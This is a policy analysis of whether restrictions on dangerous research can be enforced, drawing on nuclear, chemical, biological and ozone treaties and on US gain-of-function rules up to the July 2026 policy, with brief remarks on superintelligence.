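Countries are more likely to accept a limit if they can see whether their rivals are close to breaking it. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, calls this the problem of "threshold observability". In 1949 American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting its radioactive dust. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the test had happened until they saw more evidence. Rehman expects no equivalent signal from the first superintelligence. Governments might disagree for some time about whether it existed, and a country that can't tell how close its rival is to building one may assume the worst.

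Biology has the same problem. An altered virus in a freezer gives off no signal that a distant sensor could detect, and a successful experiment looks much like a failed one from outside the building.

The air filters that detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 did so only after the bomb existed. They did not show how close the Soviet Union had been the year before. Inspectors later missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme, although they regularly visited the country. Nuclear tests are easy to observe, but progress towards them has often been hard to see. A restriction that has to prevent the first success depends on detecting that progress, a problem that nuclear control never fully solved either.

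Rehman also notes that nuclear security ultimately means controlling people, whereas AI safety means controlling both people and a system that might outwit its makers. A pathogen, too, can spread without anyone's help, though it doesn't plan.

### What an imperfect comparison can still show

Defenders of the comparison generally accept these differences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relies mainly on nuclear arms control but concedes that no analogy captures everything about AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a study by Vermeer that compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer found useful lessons in each but no perfect model. Hatz goes further, arguing that differences can be informative too, because learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail elsewhere can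 keep people from copying it. Evans similarly recommends studying nuclear failures to learn what doesn't work and why.

A failed attempt to control nuclear research or weapons is informative about another field only if the cause of the failure is also present there. Joliot's refusal to keep fission research secret shows that one laboratory can defeat a voluntary agreement, which applies to any field where several groups can publish the same result. The failure of the Baruch Plan is harder to apply because the Soviet Union feared a permanent American advantage. It is relevant to a proposal that would freeze one country's lead, but less relevant to one that would stop every country at the same point.

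Bomb material is easier to control than viruses or software because it is scarce, and inspectors can weigh it and detect its radiation. If careful accounting still leaves doubt about a few kilograms of plutonium, similar accounting will work even worse for viruses or software. There is good reason to expect a method that fails for bomb material to fail in these harder cases too. Success with bomb material is much weaker evidence that a method would work for them, so supporters of a restriction can't simply point to the small number of nuclear states.

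If two rivals both believe that a project could accidentally destroy them, whoever completes it, they share an interest in restricting it that the United States and the Soviet Union lacked in 1946. The collapse of the Baruch Plan is therefore weak evidence that such rivals would fail to agree.

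## Judging whether a restriction can be enforced

Rivals that both want to stop a project may still carry on with it if neither can check what the other is doing. Monitoring is also of little use if nobody can respond to a breach in time. Seven features make a restriction easier to enforce:

- a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input or facility that the restricted activity needs and that few suppliers control;
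- facilities that outsiders can see;
- distinguishability;
- few actors capable of the work;
- high cost;
- a long breakout time;
- a shared interest in restraint.

Most of the evidence for these features comes from agreements on weapons. Research is usually smaller than a weapons programme and easier to hide, so a regulator should expect restrictions on research to be harder to enforce than those agreements have been.

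### Telling permitted uses from forbidden ones

Every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, so dual use alone can't explain why governments manage to limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), attribute much of the difference to distinguishability and to integration, their term for how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology.

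They judge distinguishability by four attributes:

- **Physical characteristics:** a battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a microbe for a weapon may be identical to one for a vaccine.
- **Development:** military and civilian versions may need different production methods or the same ones.
- **Deployment:** armed forces may keep the military version in distinctive places, such as underground silos.
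- **Speed of conversion:** the longer it takes to turn a civilian product into a weapon, the more time others have to notice.

When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, governments need closer inspections. Those inspections are more dangerous to accept if the technology is used throughout a country's military and economy. An inspector who visits a drone factory to check that nobody is arming the drones may also learn trade secrets, or which buildings to bomb in a war. An inspector at a nuclear plant, by contrast, learns little about the country's tanks and aircraft.

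Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies, dividing the history into 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. The table counts the episodes in which governments reached at least one agreement to limit the technology.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart | 2 of 2 | 16 of 16 |
| Military and civilian versions hard to tell apart | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5 |

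Governments reached an agreement in all 18 episodes where distinguishability was high, but in only 4 of the 11 where it was low. Integration seems to affect how governments check an agreement more than whether they reach one. For eight of the widely used weapons, including warships and machine guns, governments avoided inspections and relied entirely on their own intelligence services.

Long-range missiles became easier to restrict once they could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites, while missiles sat in hardened silos. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed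 to limit missiles.

The purpose of a satellite, by contrast, became harder to identify. In the 1960s American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for, and the 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspections. Later spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the two countries discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviets wanted it to cover the American space shuttle. Those talks failed, as did two more rounds in the 1980s. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the inspections needed to try would reveal too much.

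The counts in the table make the evidence look stronger than it is. One treaty can cover several technologies, as a 1990 agreement on conventional forces in Europe did for aircraft, tanks and artillery, so the episodes aren't independent. Victors forced defeated countries to accept the limits on airships, railcars and torpedoes, though Vaynman and Volpe treat those three cases as neutral. Vaynman and Volpe also classified the technologies themselves, when they already knew which agreements had succeeded. And countries can agree to a limit without complying with it. Still, the gap between 18 out of 18 and 4 out of 11 is large, and records from the time support the pattern in the rocket and satellite cases.

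### Inspections that help an attacker

A government could in principle end all doubt about its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that governments refuse because inspectors who can reveal cheating can often reveal military weaknesses too. The CIA made the same point in a 1951 report, warning that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but disclose more American secrets.

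Their model has two countries. Country B could arm in secret, and country A monitors it. In each period, a secret attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it hasn't succeeded, A detects it with probability τ. Let *k* be the cost of the attempt and *G* what B would gain from new weapons, compared with its position if the agreement collapsed. Let *S* be the most that A could offer B for complying. If we ignore the discount on future benefits, B will comply if:

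[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is what B expects to lose by cheating. It includes λ because a successful attempt also becomes known. The right side is what B expects to gain.

Others have to watch a country more closely if it can arm faster. For example, suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, A needs to detect at least 11 per cent of unfinished attempts. If the chance is 30 per cent, A needs to detect at least 57 per cent.

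B also can't safely accept inspections that reveal so much that A would rather attack than keep the agreement. Suppose that in this example B would be in danger once inspections could detect 40 per cent of attempts. An agreement would then be possible with the slower technology, which needs a detection rate of only 11 per cent, but not with the faster one.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections carried no security risk, an agreement would be possible however quickly B could arm. With perfect monitoring, A would know about a breach at once and would be no worse off than without an agreement, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race until then. But an agreement that both sides prefer to an arms race may still give A no time to prevent an irreversible harm.

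They test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the leading powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and French officials thought nobody could start building one in secret. But aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

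Iraq's government faced the same problem in the 1990s. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes. The same office protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether inspections would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman think the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between openness and security. This is hard to test, because Iraq also planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, and some American leaders may have wanted to remove Saddam anyway.

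During the Cold War, better inspection methods made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed to inspect any Soviet site connected with these missiles, at any time. American officials later realised that they couldn't accept such visits to their own factories. In the second round of talks they proposed a sensor at the gate of one missile plant, which would detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The treaty included inspections that both sides considered safe.

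The two studies explain the missile agreements of the 1970s differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that missiles had become easier to tell from space rockets. Both changes happened in the same few years, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more. Coe and Vaynman also chose their three periods partly for variety. The arms races in those periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but fear of inspections didn't necessarily cause all of that spending.

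They suggest three ways to make inspections less dangerous for the countries being inspected. An independent body could visit sites and report only whether a country was complying, though the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a government might not trust it. Better remote sensors could replace some visits. Countries that already publish a lot about themselves also have less to lose from inspectors.

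### Inputs, costs and the number of capable actors

A regulator can sometimes choose which step in a process to restrict. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Production needs a few large plants that work slowly. Assembly is quick and needs little space, so it could happen at any of a country's military bases, where inspectors would see many other secrets. A ban on production is therefore much easier to enforce, even though assembly is closer to the outcome people fear.

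Restricting a wider range of activities can also make cheating easier to spot. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have verified limits on mechanised armies by banning all motor vehicles, since any vehicle would then have been a violation. No government would have accepted the economic cost. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan followed the same logic in proposing to remove every dangerous nuclear plant from national control.

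Chokepoints tend to weaken over time. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences notes that advanced capabilities gradually become ordinary. *Double or Nothing* (2020), a working paper from the University of Maryland, adds that private companies develop much of today's dual-use technology, which is largely stored and transported in digital form. Export controls on a machine can't prevent people from sending its design by email.

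High cost probably makes a restriction easier to enforce by keeping the number of owners small. Vaynman and Volpe find that governments could distinguish military drones from civilian ones until about 2006, and an agreement limited some drones. Commercial competition then made small drones cheap and common, and no agreement has limited the newer kinds. Expensive projects are usually also large and visible, though, so the record doesn't show how much cost matters by itself.

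The number of capable actors is also hard to separate from the other features. Five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and only two countries had to agree on the Cold War missile limits. Each additional party is another place to monitor and, if a single breach could cause the whole harm, another chance of failure. Private actors make enforcement harder still, because a treaty binds them only if their governments enforce it.

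The arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker proposed a broader test for individual technologies in *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*, a book he edited in 2012 on emerging chemistry and biology. According to the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, a review of the book, the subject had become urgent because science was advancing quickly and spreading around the world while security threats kept changing. Tucker asks how governable a technology is, and uses five criteria:

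- **Embodiment:** whether the technology consists mainly of equipment or of information. Equipment is easier to license and inspect.
- **Maturity:** how far it has progressed from basic research to commercial use.
- **Convergence:** how many different fields it combines. A technology that draws on several may fall between regulators.
- **Rate of advance:** how quickly it is improving, and so how soon a rule will be out of date.
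- **International diffusion:** how many countries already have it.

A restriction can be easier to enforce while a technology is new, because few people can use it, but at that stage nobody knows exactly what to forbid. By the time the danger is clear, thousands of people may depend on the technology. This is another reason to restrict an irreversible step early, even if the first definition is rough, and to let an agency revise the rules.

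Tucker thought the tacit skill needed for sophisticated misuse was concentrated in major research centres and spreading slowly. He acknowledged that experts dispute how much security this provides. If he is right, skilled people can act as a chokepoint, though a regulator can't count or seal their skill as inspectors do with nuclear material.

These criteria are useful for a government writing domestic rules. They don't include a rival's intentions or the time needed to respond to a breach, so they aren't enough to determine whether an international restriction would work.

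### Whether rivals want restraint

Some sceptics think the focus on monitoring misses the main obstacle. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, accepts that the technical problems are important but argues that people should first ask whether adversaries are willing to negotiate. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing international order while its opponents want to overturn it.

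A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which also published Trachtenberg's essay, claims that American governments become so attached to negotiations that they avoid confronting violations. They may keep observing an agreement long after the other side has stopped. If so, better sensors would achieve little, because governments would still fail to act on the violations they detected. North Korea is a partial example, since inspectors found evidence of undeclared plutonium there in 1992 and the country still tested a bomb in 2006.

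Rivals with opposed aims have sometimes reached agreements. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, finds that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control partly to contain threats to their joint dominance, because both feared that losing it would make war between them more likely. This helps to explain why they cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons while competing almost everywhere else. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as the three aims of negotiators, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Countries can therefore sign the same agreement for different reasons, as long as each prefers it to no agreement.

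Coe and Vaynman reply to a related objection, that domestic politics defeats most agreements. They think domestic opponents are so powerful because governments can't accept inspections thorough enough to reassure them. That is plausible for the Cold War, when American critics of arms control often focused on Soviet cheating, but it doesn't apply to opponents who simply want to win an arms race.

The sceptics' argument is weaker for research in which each country fears its own accidents. Even there, supporters of a restriction should say which government would respond to a breach and why it would accept the consequences of doing so.

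### Biological, chemical and ozone treaties

Three treaties show how differently restrictions can turn out. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It doesn't mention research, and it permits any work with dangerous organisms for peaceful or protective purposes. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

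The Soviet Union helped launch the convention and then greatly expanded its own secret programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. Western governments became suspicious after the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

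Governments negotiated over a verification system for the convention from 1995 to 2001. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that the proposed visits wouldn't catch cheats but would put commercial secrets and its defensive research at risk. Its objections match the two problems in Vaynman and Volpe's theory, that inspections can be too weak to detect a breach and too revealing to accept.

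Talks on strengthening the convention were still under way in 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a working group met for its ninth session in August and had five negotiating days left to finish its report. Verification and compliance is one of its seven subjects. Delegates made progress on a mechanism for reviewing scientific developments but remained deeply divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. The group's recommendations will go to a review conference in 2027. Even after a successful report, governments would still have to negotiate, pay for and accept an inspection system.

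The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has such a system. Members declare their weapons and many of the industrial plants that handle listed chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons watched the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. This work ended in 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its stock. Inspectors also visit civilian plants, about 240 a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. Chemical companies pressed for limits on these visits to protect their trade secrets, and negotiators agreed to some.

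The system works much better for declared weapons than for hidden ones. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up most of its stock, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons again. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Britain accused them of helping to develop the Novichok nerve agent used against a former spy in England in 2018, and a chemical that it believes killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

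The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. Members report their production and restrict trade with countries outside the treaty, and a fund helps poorer countries switch. Almost all CFC production has ended.

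| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount needed for serious harm | Possibly one sample, because organisms multiply | Usually tonnes for military use | Many thousands of tonnes |
| Civilian work that has to continue | Medicine, farming and research | Much of the chemical industry | Very little, once substitutes existed |
| Who can make the material | Many laboratories | Many chemical plants | At first, a few large companies |
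| How others check | Voluntary cooperation and intelligence | Declarations and inspections | Reported production and air samples |

Vaynman and Volpe's theory explains only part of the difference between the biological and chemical treaties. They score modern biology and chemistry the same, with low distinguishability, few military uses and many civilian ones, yet they place biology among the technologies with the worst prospects for agreement and chemistry in a more promising group. The quantity of material needed may explain the difference better. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and inspectors can follow the ingredients through factories. A laboratory can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive and later grow a new one from a single vial.

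The timing of the treaties could also explain the difference. In 1972 the Soviet Union still opposed inspections on its territory. By the time governments finished the chemical treaty, the Soviet Union had accepted inspections for missiles and the Cold War had ended. The United States had also abandoned biological weapons in 1969, partly because it doubted their military value, so it had less reason to insist on strict checks. Two treaties are too few to show how much of the difference comes from the science and how much from the politics.

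The ozone treaty had the easiest conditions for enforcement. Enforcers had to tell CFCs from other chemicals but seldom had to judge what a buyer intended to do with them, and no army gained an advantage by keeping them. Companies had not finished developing many of the substitutes when the treaty was signed in 1987, although substitutes are often given most of the credit for its success. The treaty gave companies a reason to invest in them by guaranteeing a market. A restriction may therefore create some of the conditions for its own success, which is a reason not to reject a proposal just because safer methods aren't ready yet.

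The CFC controls have also failed at least once. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one important CFC had risen since about 2012, although countries had declared almost no production. Scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. The increase took about five years to detect, but CFCs damage the ozone layer slowly, so governments could still prevent most of the harm.

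### Catching a breach in time

Whether detection comes soon enough depends on the breakout time. Suppose monitoring has a 20 per cent chance of detecting a breach in each month, and governments need two months to stop it. If the violator needs 12 months, they have to detect the breach in the first ten. The chance that they do is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent

If the violator needs only two months, governments can't stop the breach, because even if they discovered it on the first day, they couldn't respond before the violator finished. In general, if *d* is the monthly chance of detection, *T* the breakout time and *R* the response time, the chance of stopping a breach is 1 − (1 − *d*)^(T − R), or zero if *T* is no longer than *R*.

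| Breakout time | 20% detection, two-month response | 40% detection, two-month response | 20% detection, one-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 3 months | 20% | 40% | 36% |
| 6 months | 59% | 87% | 67% |
| 12 months | 89% | 99% | 91% |
| 24 months | 99% | Over 99% | 99% |

Better detection helps most when the breakout takes several months. When it takes only two months, doubling the chance of detection does not help, and the only remedies are a faster response or a restriction on an earlier step. For instance, a rule that forbids buying special equipment lets enforcers act sooner than one that forbids only the final experiment.

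The calculation assumes that monitors get a new, independent chance of discovering a breach each month, which is often too optimistic. Suppose half of violators work where monitors have a 40 per cent chance of noticing them each month, and the other half work where monitors never look. The average monthly chance at the start is still 20 per cent, but governments would stop only about 50 per cent of breaches that last 12 months. Iraq's secret enrichment programme before 1991 was closer to this case than to the one the calculation assumes.

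Political hesitation also lowers the 89 per cent figure. If governments acted on only half of the breaches they detected, it would fall to about 45 per cent. Governments may also need time to agree on the evidence, and a realistic response time has to include that time.

Late detection can still be useful if each new copy of a forbidden item takes time and money to make. A country that has secretly built one nuclear bomb still needs more material for a second, and others can try to cut off its supply. There is no such second chance when copies are quick and cheap to make. Suppose the authorities have a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying any given copy of a dangerous file or organism, independently of the others. Their chance of eliminating every copy would be 99 per cent with one copy, 90 per cent with ten, 37 per cent with a hundred, and about 1 in 23,000 with a thousand.

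If the number of copies of a file doubled every day, one copy would become about a thousand in ten days. A monitoring system that aimed to detect breaches within a month, which would be very fast for nuclear material, would discover this one long after anyone could reverse it. For anything that copies itself or that people can copy easily, the breakout time therefore ends when the first copy leaves the violator's control. A restriction has to stop the work before then, or at least keep the first copy from getting out.

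### Using the checklist

The seven features don't matter equally, so a regulator shouldn't just count how many are present. A chokepoint can make up for difficulty in telling permitted work from prohibited work, as it does for nuclear weapons, because inspectors know which material to follow. Nothing makes up for a breakout time shorter than the response time. A shared interest in restraint is nearly as important as having enough time to respond, because governments without that interest are unlikely to accept inspections or punish a breach.

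The answers can also change over time. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Concluding Observations* compares nuclear technology, which has limited civilian uses, with biology, which is done in many kinds of laboratory, and computing, which is available almost everywhere. Biology was once much more specialised, and drones were once easy to identify. A regulator should therefore answer the questions for the whole period the restriction is meant to last, and plan to ask them again.

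| Feature | What to ask | Answer for nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does the work need something scarce that few suppliers control? | Yes. Every bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, though several countries have learned to make their own. |
| Visible facilities | Can outsiders find the sites without being invited? | Partly. Reactors and missile silos are easy to see, but small enrichment plants and stored warheads are not. |
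| Distinguishability | Can an observer tell forbidden work from permitted work? | Only with inspections. The same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material. |
| Few capable actors | How many countries, companies or people could do it? | Few. Nine countries have the weapons. More could build them, but probably no private group could make the material. |
| High cost | Would the expense stop most of those who might try? | Yes for most, though North Korea shows that a poor country can pay if its government is determined. |
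| Slow breakout | Is there time to detect a breach and respond? | Usually years for a country that starts from nothing, but possibly months or less for one with enriched uranium. |
| Shared interest in restraint | Would the main parties be better off if everyone complied? | Yes for stopping new nuclear states. Much less so for reducing the largest arsenals. |

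## Applying the tests to pathogen and mirror-life research

Biologists have already made influenza viruses that spread more easily between mammals, and governments have argued about such gain-of-function research for fifteen years. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and many of the scientists best able to try have asked everyone not to. Limits on mirror life would therefore mostly affect planned research, unlike limits on the influenza work, which affect laboratories already doing it.

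### The H5N1 dispute

By 2011 H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people, and some virologists doubted that it could do so easily. Fouchier and Kawaoka did their ferret experiments to test this. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the American government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

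The board hoped that governments would send the details privately to people who needed them, such as officials who monitor bird flu. No system for this existed, and experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 saw no practical way to set one up quickly. They favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board considered revised papers, which explained more clearly that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The journals had published both by the end of June.

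The argument was about publication because the experiments had already happened. A review beforehand would have had much more to decide.

The voluntary pause of January 2012 applied to further H5N1 experiments but not to similar work on other viruses, and it bound only the researchers who had agreed to it. About 40 researchers ended it a year later, writing that there had been time for them to explain the benefits and safety precautions and for governments to review their rules. Nobody had used the year to measure the chance of an escape, so the pause produced little of the information that makes waiting worthwhile. The US health department did begin to review proposals for such H5N1 experiments before funding them, so the pause produced a safeguard, as the Asilomar pause had.

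### Five American restrictions

The American government has since restricted gain-of-function research five times.

| Restriction | What it covered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, October 2014 to December 2017 | Federally funded work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals | Other pathogens and all work without federal money |
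| Health department review, from December 2017 | Projects the department might fund that would create or use an enhanced pathogen able to cause a severe pandemic | Vaccine production and surveillance, which were exempt, and other funders |
| Policy of May 2024 | Federally funded work of two kinds: risky experiments on a long list of agents, and any that could produce a more dangerous pandemic pathogen | Institutions without federal money |
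| Executive order of May 2025 | Federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", suspended until officials wrote a new policy | Privately funded work, left to a later strategy |
| Policy of July 2026 | Federal funding for research with any of seven dangerous outcomes | Privately funded work and purely computational research |

The 2014 pause followed several accidents at federal laboratories and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted 10 of them. The pause's definition of dangerous research had also covered work toward treatments. Some of the exempted projects, for example, were meant to produce animals for testing treatments for MERS, a coronavirus disease that spreads from camels to people.

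This pause was better designed than the voluntary one because it was set up to answer a question. The government paid Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, and the advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small share of it needed extra oversight. The firm's estimates of accident risk still covered a fiftyfold range, partly because nobody had good data on human error in laboratories.

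The review system that replaced the pause was secretive, and the health department reviewed only a handful of projects under it. In 2018 the department allowed Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories to resume their influenza work, which the public learned from a news report the following year. In 2022 researchers at Boston University made a hybrid coronavirus, and the NIH institute that had funded related work said nobody had told it about the experiment in advance. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself, which mattered because the need for federal review of a potentially dangerous experiment depended on the source of its funding.

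The 2024 policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, would have widened the review and placed more responsibility on universities. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. They took more than 14 months, during which the suspension had no fixed end date. The order did not name any study whose result could lift it.

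### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes are an agent that:

- does more harm;
- defeats immunity or a vaccine;
- resists treatment or evades detection;
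- survives or spreads better;
- infects new hosts;
- makes a host population more susceptible;
- had been eradicated or extinct.

A footnote extends the first of these to mirror organisms. If a project only has the potential to lead to such an outcome, an agency may fund it after an independent federal panel has confirmed that it falls outside the ban.

Cobb (2026) points out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied heavily on a list of regulated pathogens, while the new policy looks at what the research might lead to. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, who supports strict limits, is pleased that the panel will consider unclear cases individually, because no list could anticipate them all. He reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Under the new policy, however, researchers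 have to guess where "a substantial risk" begins, and a cautious university may drop harmless projects to avoid the question.

Researchers still make the first judgement about their own work. Each applicant signs a statement on whether the proposal falls under the policy, the university certifies it, and the funding agency checks it. The panel may audit up to a quarter of the negative statements each year, so a mistaken one that the university and the agency missed would have at least a 75 per cent chance of escaping the audit. The severe penalties, of up to five years without federal life-science funding, should discourage lying, but they do little to prevent honest mistakes by scientists who see no danger in their work.

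Privately funded research remains the largest gap. A university that receives federal life-science funding must report any dangerous gain-of-function research it does with other money, but the policy does not forbid that research. The government encourages institutions with no federal funding to adopt similar oversight, and warns that a refusal may count against them if they later apply for federal funds. Stopping the work nationwide would require new legislation, which a group of officials is to explore.

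The policy also gives agencies two different deadlines for their guidance, 120 days (17 November 2026) and 180 days (16 January 2027). The May 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place. Separately, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending its laboratory safety rules, which have covered recombinant DNA for nearly fifty years, to all biological hazards.

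### What defenders of the research fear losing

Microbiologists object mainly to how much the policy covers. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a statement from ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and better training. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease and biosafety specialists have similar worries about preparedness.

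Supporters of this research argue that it helps surveillance, because health officials collect far more bird flu samples than they can study closely and need to know which genetic changes are dangerous. When H5N1 spread among American dairy cows in 2024, laboratories checked its genes for changes that earlier research had linked to spread in mammals. But the same change can have different effects in different strains, and scientists learned of some warning signs from natural outbreaks rather than from experiments. Warnings can also come too late to help, because laboratories often publish sequences months after the samples were collected.

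The argument that this research helps develop vaccines and drugs is stronger in some areas than in others. Researchers can use altered viruses to test whether a vaccine would still work if the natural virus changed, and the results can help officials decide which strains to prepare for. The American drug regulator also expects companies that develop antiviral drugs to study how viruses become resistant, yet resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes. The policy states that it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products, so the new panel will have to decide which of these studies count as dangerous. Researchers could answer some of these questions more safely, for example by studying single viral proteins, which cannot infect anyone.

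### Weighing the influenza experiments

An altered influenza virus meets the test of irreversibility. Health authorities might contain the first few infections, but influenza spreads quickly and often before people feel ill. Whether the benefits justify that risk depends on how likely an escape is.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure for deaths from an accidental pandemic is 20 million. At Gryphon Scientific's estimated risk of 0.002 to 0.1 per cent a year, American research would then cause between 400 and 20,000 deaths a year on average. Natural influenza pandemics happen about every 30 years. If each killed 2 million people, roughly the toll in 1957 and in 1968, they would cause about 67,000 deaths a year on average. The research would have to prevent between 0.6 and 30 per cent of those deaths to offset the ones it caused.

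A research programme that improved the choice of vaccines might conceivably prevent 0.6 per cent of deaths, but nobody has shown that these experiments could prevent close to 30 per cent. The case for the research would be stronger if natural pandemics were deadlier. If they also killed 20 million people each, the share of deaths the research would need to prevent would fall to between 0.06 and 3 per cent.

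The accident rate is therefore among the most valuable things to learn, and scientists can study it without making a dangerous virus. They can test equipment, examine past accidents, and observe how often staff make mistakes. A pause on the riskiest experiments would be worthwhile if it funded such studies and ended when they were complete. The suspension of 2025 did not meet this condition, and the permanent funding ban that replaced it depends on a judgement that the benefits can never be large enough. Officials must, however, review the policy at least every four years.

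The best reasons for a limit are that outsiders bear most of the harm and that small risks add up over many laboratories. Both apply regardless of who funds the research, so a licence required of every laboratory, with a cap on how many could do this work, would address them better than a condition on federal grants. It would also let the government continue the few projects for which no safer method exists. This looks enforceable within one country, because the work needs high-containment laboratories that regulators can find, but other countries would still set their own rules.

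### The horsepox synthesis

A Canadian project is an example of research that American funding rules don't cover. In 2016 a small team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta rebuilt the horsepox virus from DNA ordered by mail. Horsepox is related to smallpox but isn't known to be a serious danger to people, and it may no longer exist in nature. The work reportedly took about six months and cost about $100,000. Tonix, an American drug company, supported it in the hope of developing a safer smallpox vaccine.

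Critics feared that publishing the work would make smallpox easier to recreate. Evans thought the possibility had been obvious since 2002, when other scientists synthesised poliovirus. *Science* and *Nature Communications* rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after its committee on dual-use research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The case resembles the unilateralist's curse in two ways, since one team did the experiment and one of three journals published it. Other poxvirus laboratories presumably had the necessary skills, but there is no sign that any had tried. Nobody asked for their views in advance, so it isn't certain how many would have refrained.

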